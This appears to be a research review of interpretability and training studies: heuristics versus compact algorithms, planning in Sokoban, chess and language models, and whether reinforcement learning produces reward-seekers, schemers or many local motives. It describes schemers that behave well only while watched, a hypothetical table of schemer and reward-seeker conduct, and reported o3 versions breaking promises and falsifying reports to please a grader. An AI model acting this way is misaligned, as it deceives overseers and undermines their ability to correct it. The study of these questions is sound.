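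A compact circuit can still be a heuristic. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Its circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text instead of keeping an exact count. A very long list dilutes the average, so the model closes a nested list with only one bracket. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

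Sparsity also makes individual weights easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Forcing more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But the OpenAI researchers have struggled to keep circuits clear in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

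Their training method makes the working circuits smaller but also produces many neurons that never activate. The penalty on neuron activity had both effects in earlier experiments.

### Larger models and longer training

Larger models do not clearly rely less on heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found similar arithmetic rules in Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B. The larger model multiplied with 99% accuracy, compared with 84% for the smaller one, so a model can improve considerably while still relying on many narrow rules. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that about 40 plus about 50 makes about 92.

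Shared representations seem to get stronger with size, at least in Othello. According to Singh and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues found a representation of the board even in one-layer transformers, and a stronger one in deeper transformers.

A network's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it has learned a compact algorithm or a collection of heuristics. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it gave the wrong total every time. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either a single way to count or enough separate rules to cover both cases.

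Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence in more recent models. Researchers have found orderly geometric representations of counting, colours and days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a model forms unified representations of topics that its training data cover well and fragmented ones elsewhere. They also cite Morris and colleagues, who argue that language models memorise until the amount of data passes a threshold that depends on model size. If so, enlarging a model without adding data could favour memorisation, which would agree with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorised more.

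The best evidence on training length comes from Pythia-6.9B, because its developers released copies saved throughout training. Nikankin and colleagues examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final model's rules appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that still followed the same rules at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer cut accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the model had relied on a different method earlier.

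Longer training therefore refined Pythia's heuristics instead of replacing them with a general procedure. But even at the end of training, Pythia answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, so we cannot tell from this model whether one that masters arithmetic would eventually switch to a general procedure.

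## Under what training conditions do networks learn to plan toward a goal?

Planning requires a goal, unlike adding numbers or listing legal moves. The most detailed evidence that networks can learn to plan comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

### The puzzle and the network

A standard Sokoban level is an 8-by-8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player has to push a box onto every target and can't pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target often blocks the way to another box.

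*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network design that later researchers examined. Its memory has the same layout as the level, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square. In the main version, three layers run three times before every move, and the memory carries over to the next move. The design has no built-in search procedure or model of how boxes move.

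In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent on 900,000 levels for 250 million moves. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for each box pushed off a target and 0.01 per move. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind.

### Reading the plan and changing it

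Good play could come from planning or from many well-tuned heuristics, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network. They trained simple decoders to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Decoders given only the network's activity for one square did far better than decoders given the level itself. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

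The researchers then tested whether these plans control behaviour. They built levels where the agent normally takes a short route rather than a long one. They then altered its activity so that it represented the short route as squares it would never use and the first step of the long route as part of its plan. When the routes were for the agent itself, it solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the alteration worked in 56–81% of attempts, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

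Evidence also suggests that the agent revises poor plans. In one set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box is at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the target blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for a few steps at the start, which gave it extra computation but no new information. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, one when it was four, two when it was ten and three when it was fourteen. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan grew backward from the far end until it reached the target. The agent then planned to move the first box out of the way.

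To find out when planning emerged, the researchers examined copies of the network saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies with the most readable plans also gained the most from extra thinking time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the interventions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit later plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for when to stop and think.

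Their agent had also learned to walk in circles, mostly at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps before moving eliminated about 75% of these early circles. Its plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. The agent apparently circled to get more time to plan, and the habit survived training because the mistakes it prevented would have reduced the reward more than the extra steps did.

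### A planner made of local rules

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in channels, each holding one number per square. For example, a "push right" channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right.

The weights first mark short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and extension rules then lengthen them. If a box is going to move right from one square, one rule adds a move right from the next square, and a matching rule works backward from the target. The rules that add turns are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. Obstacles produce negative activity, which the same extension rules pass back along the path, erasing its last steps so an alternative can form. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other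 until only the stronger one remains.

Of the 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Four other networks trained from different random starts had the same kinds of extension and competition rules. Making the extension weights 1.4 times larger also let the original network, which was trained on small grids, solve a 40 by 40 level.

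It is debatable whether this counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a mechanism that predicts the value of several competing plans and picks the best, and found none, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. The later analysis supports a middle position, in which pieces of a path compete locally but no part of the network scores whole plans. The agent prefers short routes without measuring their length, because a short path usually connects to its target first.

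Whether such a planner is compact depends on what we compare it with. An extension rule from one channel to another uses the same 3 by 3 block of nine weights at every square. Separate versions for all 64 squares would take 576 weights, and storing a solution for every possible level would take vastly more. The rules also keep working in unfamiliar conditions. Bush and colleagues found that their agent still formed plans in levels with six boxes, and even after they removed it from the board.

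But much of this compactness comes from the network's design, which forces it to use the same weights on every square. OthelloGPT, which lacks this constraint, has many neurons tied to particular squares. The Sokoban network also has 20 channels for the four directions of box movement, although some of this duplication is useful because it lets the network store distant moves separately from imminent ones. Its rules only connect boxes to targets, and it has no apparent way to accept a different kind of goal, whereas a general search program could.

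Some AI alignment researchers have argued that gradient descent should rarely produce a general search program. Such a program can be short, but it has to examine many possibilities, and a network has only a fixed amount of computation for each move. Gradient descent also does not directly favour short programs. The Sokoban planner partly fits this argument, since it uses learned shortcuts and extends many paths in parallel. But its local heuristics share a representation of the outcome, so the network as a whole has goal-directed structure.

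### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines whether the network itself looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, without this search. The paper uses puzzles that the network solves correctly and that are hard to solve without considering later moves.

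They used activation patching, replacing the network's activity at one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move. Blocking the link through which one attention head carries information back from that square also made the correct move less likely. A decoder could predict the later move from the network's activity.

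These tests show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose positions where look-ahead was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

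The network can also favor the correct move in an intermediate layer but output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers and collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. The three tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 61.6% of the puzzles, blocking the one link between the two moves had a larger effect than blocking the same head's other 4,095 links together.

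Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, but the network's last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight the network gave to avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network therefore looks ahead but also uses a safety heuristic that can override its plan. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed and made it fail 129 it had solved, so the heuristic is sometimes useful.

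Leela's network learns to predict which moves an explicit search will examine most, so its training signal already contains the results of looking ahead. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, learned only from rewards.

### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for words that come later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

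The intervention is good evidence of planning, because changing the intended ending also changed the words before it. But the plan covers only one line of verse. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind rest on effects measured in particular prompts, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. Arghal and colleagues decoded multi-step plans from GPT-OSS-20B, but only for small grid mazes. Neither the verse study nor the maze study varied how the model was trained, so they are evidence that language models can plan, but not of which training conditions cause planning.

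### A proof that rewards can teach search

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, proved that reinforcement learning can teach a simplified transformer to search. The task is to find a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. Every junction has k branches, and the transformer cannot see the tree in advance. At each step it moves down a branch or back up, and observes only whether it has reached a junction, a dead end or the goal. It gets a reward only at the goal, and an attempt ends in failure if it tries the same branch twice.

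The transformer learns depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up, and tries the next. One attention head retrieves the branches the agent has already tried at the current junction. Another responds to dead ends by favouring a move back up. When the agent has tried every branch at a junction, the signals against repeating them make moving back up the best option.

The proof uses a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easier to harder. The agent first trains on trees of depth one, where every branch from the start leads directly to a dead end or the goal. It learns to solve these almost perfectly but does badly on deeper trees. With k branches at each junction, its success rate at depth l is at most proportional to 1/k^(l−1), so with three branches, each additional level cuts this limit to a third. In a tree of depth one, the agent never has to backtrack from a junction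 below the start after all its branches have failed.

Trees of depth two include that situation. After training on them as well, the agent succeeds with probability close to 1 on trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum. Adding this one new kind of situation is enough because deeper trees only repeat the same steps. In simulations with three branches per junction, which tested trees up to depth four, the first stage of training took 1,000 updates and the second took 49,600.

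The result shows that this curriculum is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Yang and colleagues do not compare it with training from the start on trees of depth two or on a mixture of depths. The second stage of the proof also freezes three of the four sets of weights, which ordinary training would not do.

The theorem also shows that an agent can search for a goal without representing it internally. In the solution that the transformer approaches, the weights for the "goal" label are zero, because the attempt ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal. The agent still explores systematically and avoids failure.

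A small preference for speed can determine which search strategy is best. Without discounting, every strategy that always finds the goal earns the same reward. If later rewards count for slightly less, and the goal is more likely to lie along some branches than others, the best policy is to try the most likely branches first. The discount breaks the tie, as the mildest length penalty does in genetic programming.

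### Skilled pursuit of the wrong target

A network that plans well may not have learned the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

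"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earned identical rewards in every training level, so the reward could not determine which goal the network learned. Another factor must have, such as which goal was easier to learn. Adding any number of levels with the coin at the end would not have removed this ambiguity. Training was ambiguous in the same way for the transformers that counted brackets instead of checking their nesting.

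Placing the coin at random in only a few per cent of the training levels made the agent run past it much less often. Those were the only levels in which the two targets earned different rewards. Training tasks therefore have to differ in ways that matter for the goal, because thousands of new walls and obstacles can teach an agent to move well without teaching it where to go.

In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it always made sense to collect them. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than they could use, much as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key for a door that no longer existed.

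### Which conditions have researchers compared?

Most studies of internal plans start from a network that already plays well. The most useful comparisons of training conditions come from Guez and colleagues. The table gives the share of new Sokoban levels that each of their networks solved after 20 million and 1 billion training steps.

| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
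| DRC, with a grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network without memory | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM, with a memory that has no grid layout | 5% | 74% |

The LSTM did worst, so memory alone did not help. A memory laid out like the board made learning much faster, but the deep network without memory nearly caught up. Extra thinking time increased the DRC's success on medium levels by about 5%, while a simpler LSTM gained nothing. Planning does not require memory, because Bush and colleagues found evidence of internal plans in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, and Leela's network looks ahead within a single forward pass.

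There is also some evidence that depth helps. When networks made nine layer computations per move, a single layer repeated nine times did worse than three layers repeated three times. Nine different layers, each used once, learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the three repeated layers. The single repeated layer also had far fewer weights, so the comparison does not separate depth from size. Bush and colleagues could read planned moves from both the nine-layer and the single-layer designs.

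Guez and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training levels from 1,000 to 900,000. With 10,000 levels, the three-layer DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller one-layer version. The larger network relied less on memorised levels here, unlike the wider transformers in the in-context learning experiments.

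Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than networks trained on a larger collection. Guez and colleagues think a large collection works as a natural curriculum because its easier levels give the agent early successes to build on. In reinforcement learning, diversity may therefore help a network discover a solution at all, as well as making memorisation harder.

Together with the CoinRun result, this makes task diversity the best-supported condition. Training on varied levels improves performance on new ones, and training on levels that separate the possible targets affects which target the agent pursues. The evidence also favours sufficient depth and a memory suited to the task, though in both comparisons the networks differed in other ways too. More training helps at first, but most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared early in training.

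Even these comparisons mostly concern performance. To show that diversity produces planning, researchers would need to train otherwise identical networks on few and many levels, then look for plans inside each network and try to change those plans. Bush and colleagues list the roles of network design and environment as open questions.

The successful cases also had other conditions that may encourage planning. Sokoban penalizes short-sighted moves, Leela learns from the results of an explicit search, and Yang and colleagues' transformer follows a staged curriculum. None of the studies removed the condition to see whether planning still appeared. These comparisons also don't isolate the effects of gradient noise or weight decay.

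## Does reinforcement learning select one overriding aim or many local motives?

The Sokoban networks had only one kind of goal to learn, because the game rewards only one kind of success. Language models go through reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and a model could earn high reward on all of them with a single aim, such as getting a good score, or with a separate motive for each kind of task.

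### The compression argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training can favour an explicit objective because it is compact. Training methods tend to produce simple solutions, and a complicated set of behaviours can be described briefly as an objective plus a way of searching for actions that achieve it. The network can then work out the right action for each situation instead of storing it.

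The saving should be largest when tasks differ in detail but share a structure. Chess has an enormous number of positions, and a search guided by learned judgments works in all of them. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, so search would save nothing, and random labels have no structure for a network to compress.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when search is worth learning. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies (ways of choosing actions). Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the environment has N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a search procedure that adds x bits in every situation uses up f(x) bits of training. The rest goes into heuristics, divided among the situations, so each situation gets

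(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose training supplies 5,000 bits, and a search procedure that adds 20 bits takes 1,000 bits to build. The table gives the bits available for each situation.

| Situations | Heuristics only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 420 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 24 |

Search is better when there are more than 50 situations. That threshold is 1,000 divided by 20, so it doesn't depend on the amount of training, provided there is enough to build the search procedure. In this model, a wider variety of tasks favours search, but more optimization on the same tasks doesn't.

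Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the situations have nothing in common. The Sokoban planner reused a few local rules in every level, so training did not have to build separate heuristics for each level. Heuristics that transfer between situations raise the threshold and may remove the advantage of a general search.

### Slow searches and untidy solutions

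A short program can take a long time to run. If the warehouse robot has three possible moves at each step, trying every 20-step route means checking about 3.5 billion of them, whereas it can follow a stored route immediately. But a route-finder that records the squares it has checked needs to check each one only once, so a floor of 400 squares takes at most 400 checks. How much a preference for speed counts against search therefore depends on the problem.

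The answer also depends on how many steps the network can take when it runs. A single pass allows a fixed number, but a language model can take many more by writing out its reasoning first. If training penalizes long answers, habits that skip the reasoning regain some of their advantage. Hubinger and colleagues thought that finely tuned heuristics would often be the better solution when developers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it.

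Another objection is that gradient descent has no general tendency to simplify what a network has learned. Once a set of rules earns full reward, the reward no longer favours a shorter program. Weight decay may favour one, but gradient descent's small steps might never reach it. In Pythia, for example, training kept refining the arithmetic rules instead of replacing them.

### Motives built up by reinforcement

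Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained on reward need not want reward. If an agent is rewarded for putting away trash, training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising trash, approaching it and putting it in the bin. None of these computations has to represent the reward.

Shard theory applies the same idea to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Over time this produces a motive concerned with friendship. If networks learn in a similar way, reinforcement should leave them with many such motives.

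Turner's argument shows that an agent can earn high reward without representing reward. The transformer that provably learned to search a tree is an example, since its weights for the "goal" label were zero. But the argument does not rule out that some agents will represent reward and pursue it. *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An algorithm that predicts the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction does choose by reward. Language-model training usually adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, which fits Turner's account better. However, language models are also trained on a great deal of text about training and grading, so they have a concept of reward that reinforcement could strengthen.

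### Counting possible goals

Schemers are AIs that behave well in training to gain influence they can later use for a goal of their own. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, such as money, scientific discovery or paperclips. According to the counting argument, because there are so many such goals, training is more likely to produce a schemer than an AI with one particular aim, such as reward.

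Critics reply that we can't infer how probable each solution is from the number of possible solutions. For example, networks can learn modular addition from 30% of the 12,769 input pairs, even though each of the remaining 8,938 pairs has 113 possible answers. About 10^18,350 different functions fit the training data, and only one of them is addition, so counting functions would wrongly lead us to expect that networks never learn to add.

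A preference for simplicity can completely offset the advantage long-term goals have from being numerous. Suppose each extra bit in a solution's description halves its probability. Specifying one of 1,024 long-term goals takes 10 bits, so each goal is 1,024 times less probable than an aim that needs no such specification. Together, the 1,024 goals are as probable as that one aim.

A schemer may also need additional machinery. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a schemer has to pursue reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If that condition never makes a difference in training, the circuits for it may decay or never form. In the example, machinery that takes three extra bits to specify would make all the schemers together eight times less probable than the simpler aim. But a pretrained model might already be able to reason about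 means and ends, and then the machinery would add little. Without a measurement of which aims training tends to produce, the counting argument is weak evidence in either direction.

### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model treats an AI's decisions as the combined result of many internal computations, some of which are active only in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning strengthens a computation if the actions it makes more likely earn reward. We can predict which computations will last by tracing the effects of those actions. In a coding task, for example, an action may raise the reward by making tests pass, which gives the computation behind it more influence over the AI's behaviour after training. A motive is fit if acting on it tends to preserve or increase its influence.

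Redwood Research describes three families of motives that can be fully fit. Fitness-seekers pursue influence itself or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers pursue a goal that influence would later let them achieve. Kludges of motivations combine aims less directly tied to selection, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together happen to earn full reward.

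Suppose the warehouse robot gets a reward whenever a scanner at the packing desk registers the parcel that a customer ordered. One version has a kludge of separate aims, which are to put the right parcel on the desk, turn the barcode upward and keep the aisles clear. Another aims to make the scanner register a success. A third aims to fill the warehouse with robots over the next decade, and delivers parcels because the company replaces unreliable robots. All three behave identically while the scanner works. The table shows how we would expect each version to behave in situations that never came up in training.

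| New situation | Kludge | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner starts accepting any parcel | Still fetches the right one | Brings the nearest one | Fetches the right one if staff might notice |
| Staff offer it real control over its own reward | Probably goes on fetching | Sets the reward to maximum | Declines, so that staff keep using it |
| Nobody will ever check or replace it again | Still fetches parcels | Unclear, since there may be no reward to seek | Pursues its long-term goal |

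If the scanner had accepted any parcel during training, the best policy would not have been to bring the right one, because walking to the correct shelf takes longer. A fully fit kludge would have included a habit of bringing the nearest parcel. The motive developers intend is therefore fully fit only if the reward has no such flaws.

Even an aim that applies in every context may not extend far into the future. Redwood Research distinguishes seeking the reward for a whole episode from seeking the return on a single action, which is

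Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for picking up a parcel and 10 for delivering it, with no discount. The reward for the episode is 11, but once the robot has the parcel, the return on its next action is only 10. An AI that cares about the return on each action has one general aim, but that aim concerns a different quantity at each step. Its actions would have less reason to work together toward a long-term plan. Other fitness-seekers would give up reward now in order to stay in use.

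### When a general motive gains ground

According to the behavioral selection model, local motives are at a disadvantage when training keeps introducing new situations. In a new environment, the AI has no local motive that fits the task, but it may already know which actions will earn reward. A general motive to get reward favours those actions immediately, and their success strengthens that motive.

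Suppose the company gives the robot 20 new jobs, such as sorting, weighing and cleaning, each with a different kind of reward. The robot succeeds 50 times at each job during training, and each success adds one unit of strength to every motive that favoured the successful actions. Each job's own motive gains 50 units, while the general motive gains 1,000 because it favoured the successful actions in all 20 jobs. This assumes that the general motive already exists and that the robot can work out what each job rewards. Otherwise the general motive can't help the robot choose its actions.

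If all 20 jobs instead involve bringing different things to the same scanner, one motive, to bring whatever the order says, is enough for all of them. It also ends up with 1,000 units, so the motive to get reward loses its advantage. The model includes this exception because developers might use only a few kinds of reward, such as automatic tests and a second AI that rates answers. One motive for each kind could then earn full reward.

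The relevant factor here is the diversity of rewards, which can stay low even when tasks are diverse, as in CoinRun. Training on a thousand new shelf layouts could favour a general ability to find routes without changing what the robot aims to do with it.

Local motives are also faster and more reliable in familiar situations, because the AI doesn't need to work out what will earn reward. A reward-seeker could use the same habits most of the time and override them only when they would fail. In ordinary use, it would then be very hard to distinguish from a kludge of local motives.

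Training also stops well before it has found the fittest behaviour. Models often finish reinforcement learning without ever trying ways to cheat that would have earned more reward. If a few early attempts at cheating are penalized, a model may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Its final motives then depend more on what the model was like before training and the order of its experiences, and less on how fit those motives are.

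Evolution is one precedent for motives that differ from the selection criterion. Hubinger and colleagues note that people generally don't explicitly value spreading their genes, although evolution selected for that. But our ancestors didn't know about genes, so a desire to spread them could not have guided anyone's choices. Language models do know about graders, so a general motive to satisfy them is more feasible.

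### Testing and reflection

Developers usually test a model and change its training before release, which adds another kind of selection. Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to be noticeable at first. In an "honest test", developers actually give the AI control over its own reward in an isolated environment. An AI that cares only about reward should take that control if it believes the offer. Training against this behaviour may teach the AI to distrust such offers, or favour AIs that forgo the reward to stay in use.

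A later clarification of the behavioral selection model stresses that motives matter because different ones can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterward. It also says that the model's most important omission is reflection. An AI that thinks about its own motives might revise them, and this could influence its aims more than reward does. Reflection might also make a kludge more unified without further training. AIs that share memories or communicate could change one another's motives, much as human motives depend on culture as well as evolution. The model can't predict the outcome of these processes.

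### How much can a pass-or-fail reward teach?

Pass-or-fail rewards carry little information. If an AI succeeds with probability p, the result of an episode provides on average

−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1% or 99%. A million episodes therefore provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Learning to predict text provides far more. If each token carries 2 bits of surprise on average, a single passage of 1,000 tokens provides 2,000 bits.

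Rewards carry so little information that it is hard for reinforcement learning to build a complicated motive from nothing, but choosing among existing motives takes very little. Picking one out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and making a separate choice for each of 50 contexts takes about 500. This suggests that reinforcement learning relies heavily on what pretraining supplied, but it is compatible with either one aim or many.

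Experiments on reasoning support the idea that reinforcement learning selects from what a model learned in pretraining. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning could match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, without having to settle on one. Selecting strategies sometimes improved performance more than refining them did. However, these strategies were ways of solving problems, and a model could use many of them to pursue a single aim.

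Sparse rewards handicap motives that are rarely useful. Suppose a motive applies in some episodes, is active in half of those, and raises their success rate from 50% to 60% when active. After 100 episodes where it applies, the difference it makes is about as large as the random error in measuring it. Reaching that point takes 100 episodes of training if the motive applies everywhere, but 100,000 if it applies in one episode out of 1,000. A general motive with the same benefit therefore gets a large head start, though with enough training the local motive can still catch up in its own context.

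The number of weights that training changes is no better a guide to motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a method that restricts how training can change each layer, to make one copy of gpt-oss-120b loyal to users, one to the company's leadership and one to an automatic grader. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, for example, a LoRA update of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million weights, but it can slightly change almost every weight. A restricted update can therefore have broad effects on behaviour, and counting the changed weights would not show how restricted the update was or how many motives it had affected.

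### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more informative test is to change a model's beliefs about what earns reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs cause changes in behaviour. Changing the beliefs should change the model's actions if it has a motive that refers to the grader, but not if it is following a fixed habit.

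The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set might state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while a second set reverses this. The two preferences must conflict because if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might assume that users shared it and follow it for the users' sake.

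Suppose a model uses the first style in 80% of its programs when the grader supposedly prefers it, and in 30% when users supposedly do. The gap is 50 percentage points. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds to make gaps comparable when rates are close to 0 or 100%. The gap in log-odds here is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

They checked the method on the three copies of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties. It correctly identified the loyalties to leadership and to the grader. It was less successful with the copy trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tests.

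The researchers then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to all the documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

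Beliefs about the grader also affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
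| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave similar results. The models' written reasoning was a poorer measure, because both the early and late versions mentioned graders in about 30% of their transcripts in tests aimed at reward-seeking.

This is good evidence that reinforcement strengthened a motive broad enough to cover both coding style and broken promises, because a collection of fixed habits would not change to suit what the model had just learned about the grader. But the motive need not be overriding. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they tested mostly short coding tasks. The results are compatible with a kludge in which pleasing the grader is the main motive in coding and other motives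 dominate elsewhere. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer, because both would do what they believe the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from inside another model. In Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore contributed to performance, but this result doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour depended on it.

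The o3 result comes from a single training run. In the first reported attempt to reproduce it on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

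Measuring selection directly during training would help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers have tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Applied to motives, it could show whether a general motive gains strength in each new environment.

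### Does cheating spread?

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. A model could learn this as a narrow trick, or it could learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Which one it learned should affect how it responds to new beliefs about the grader.

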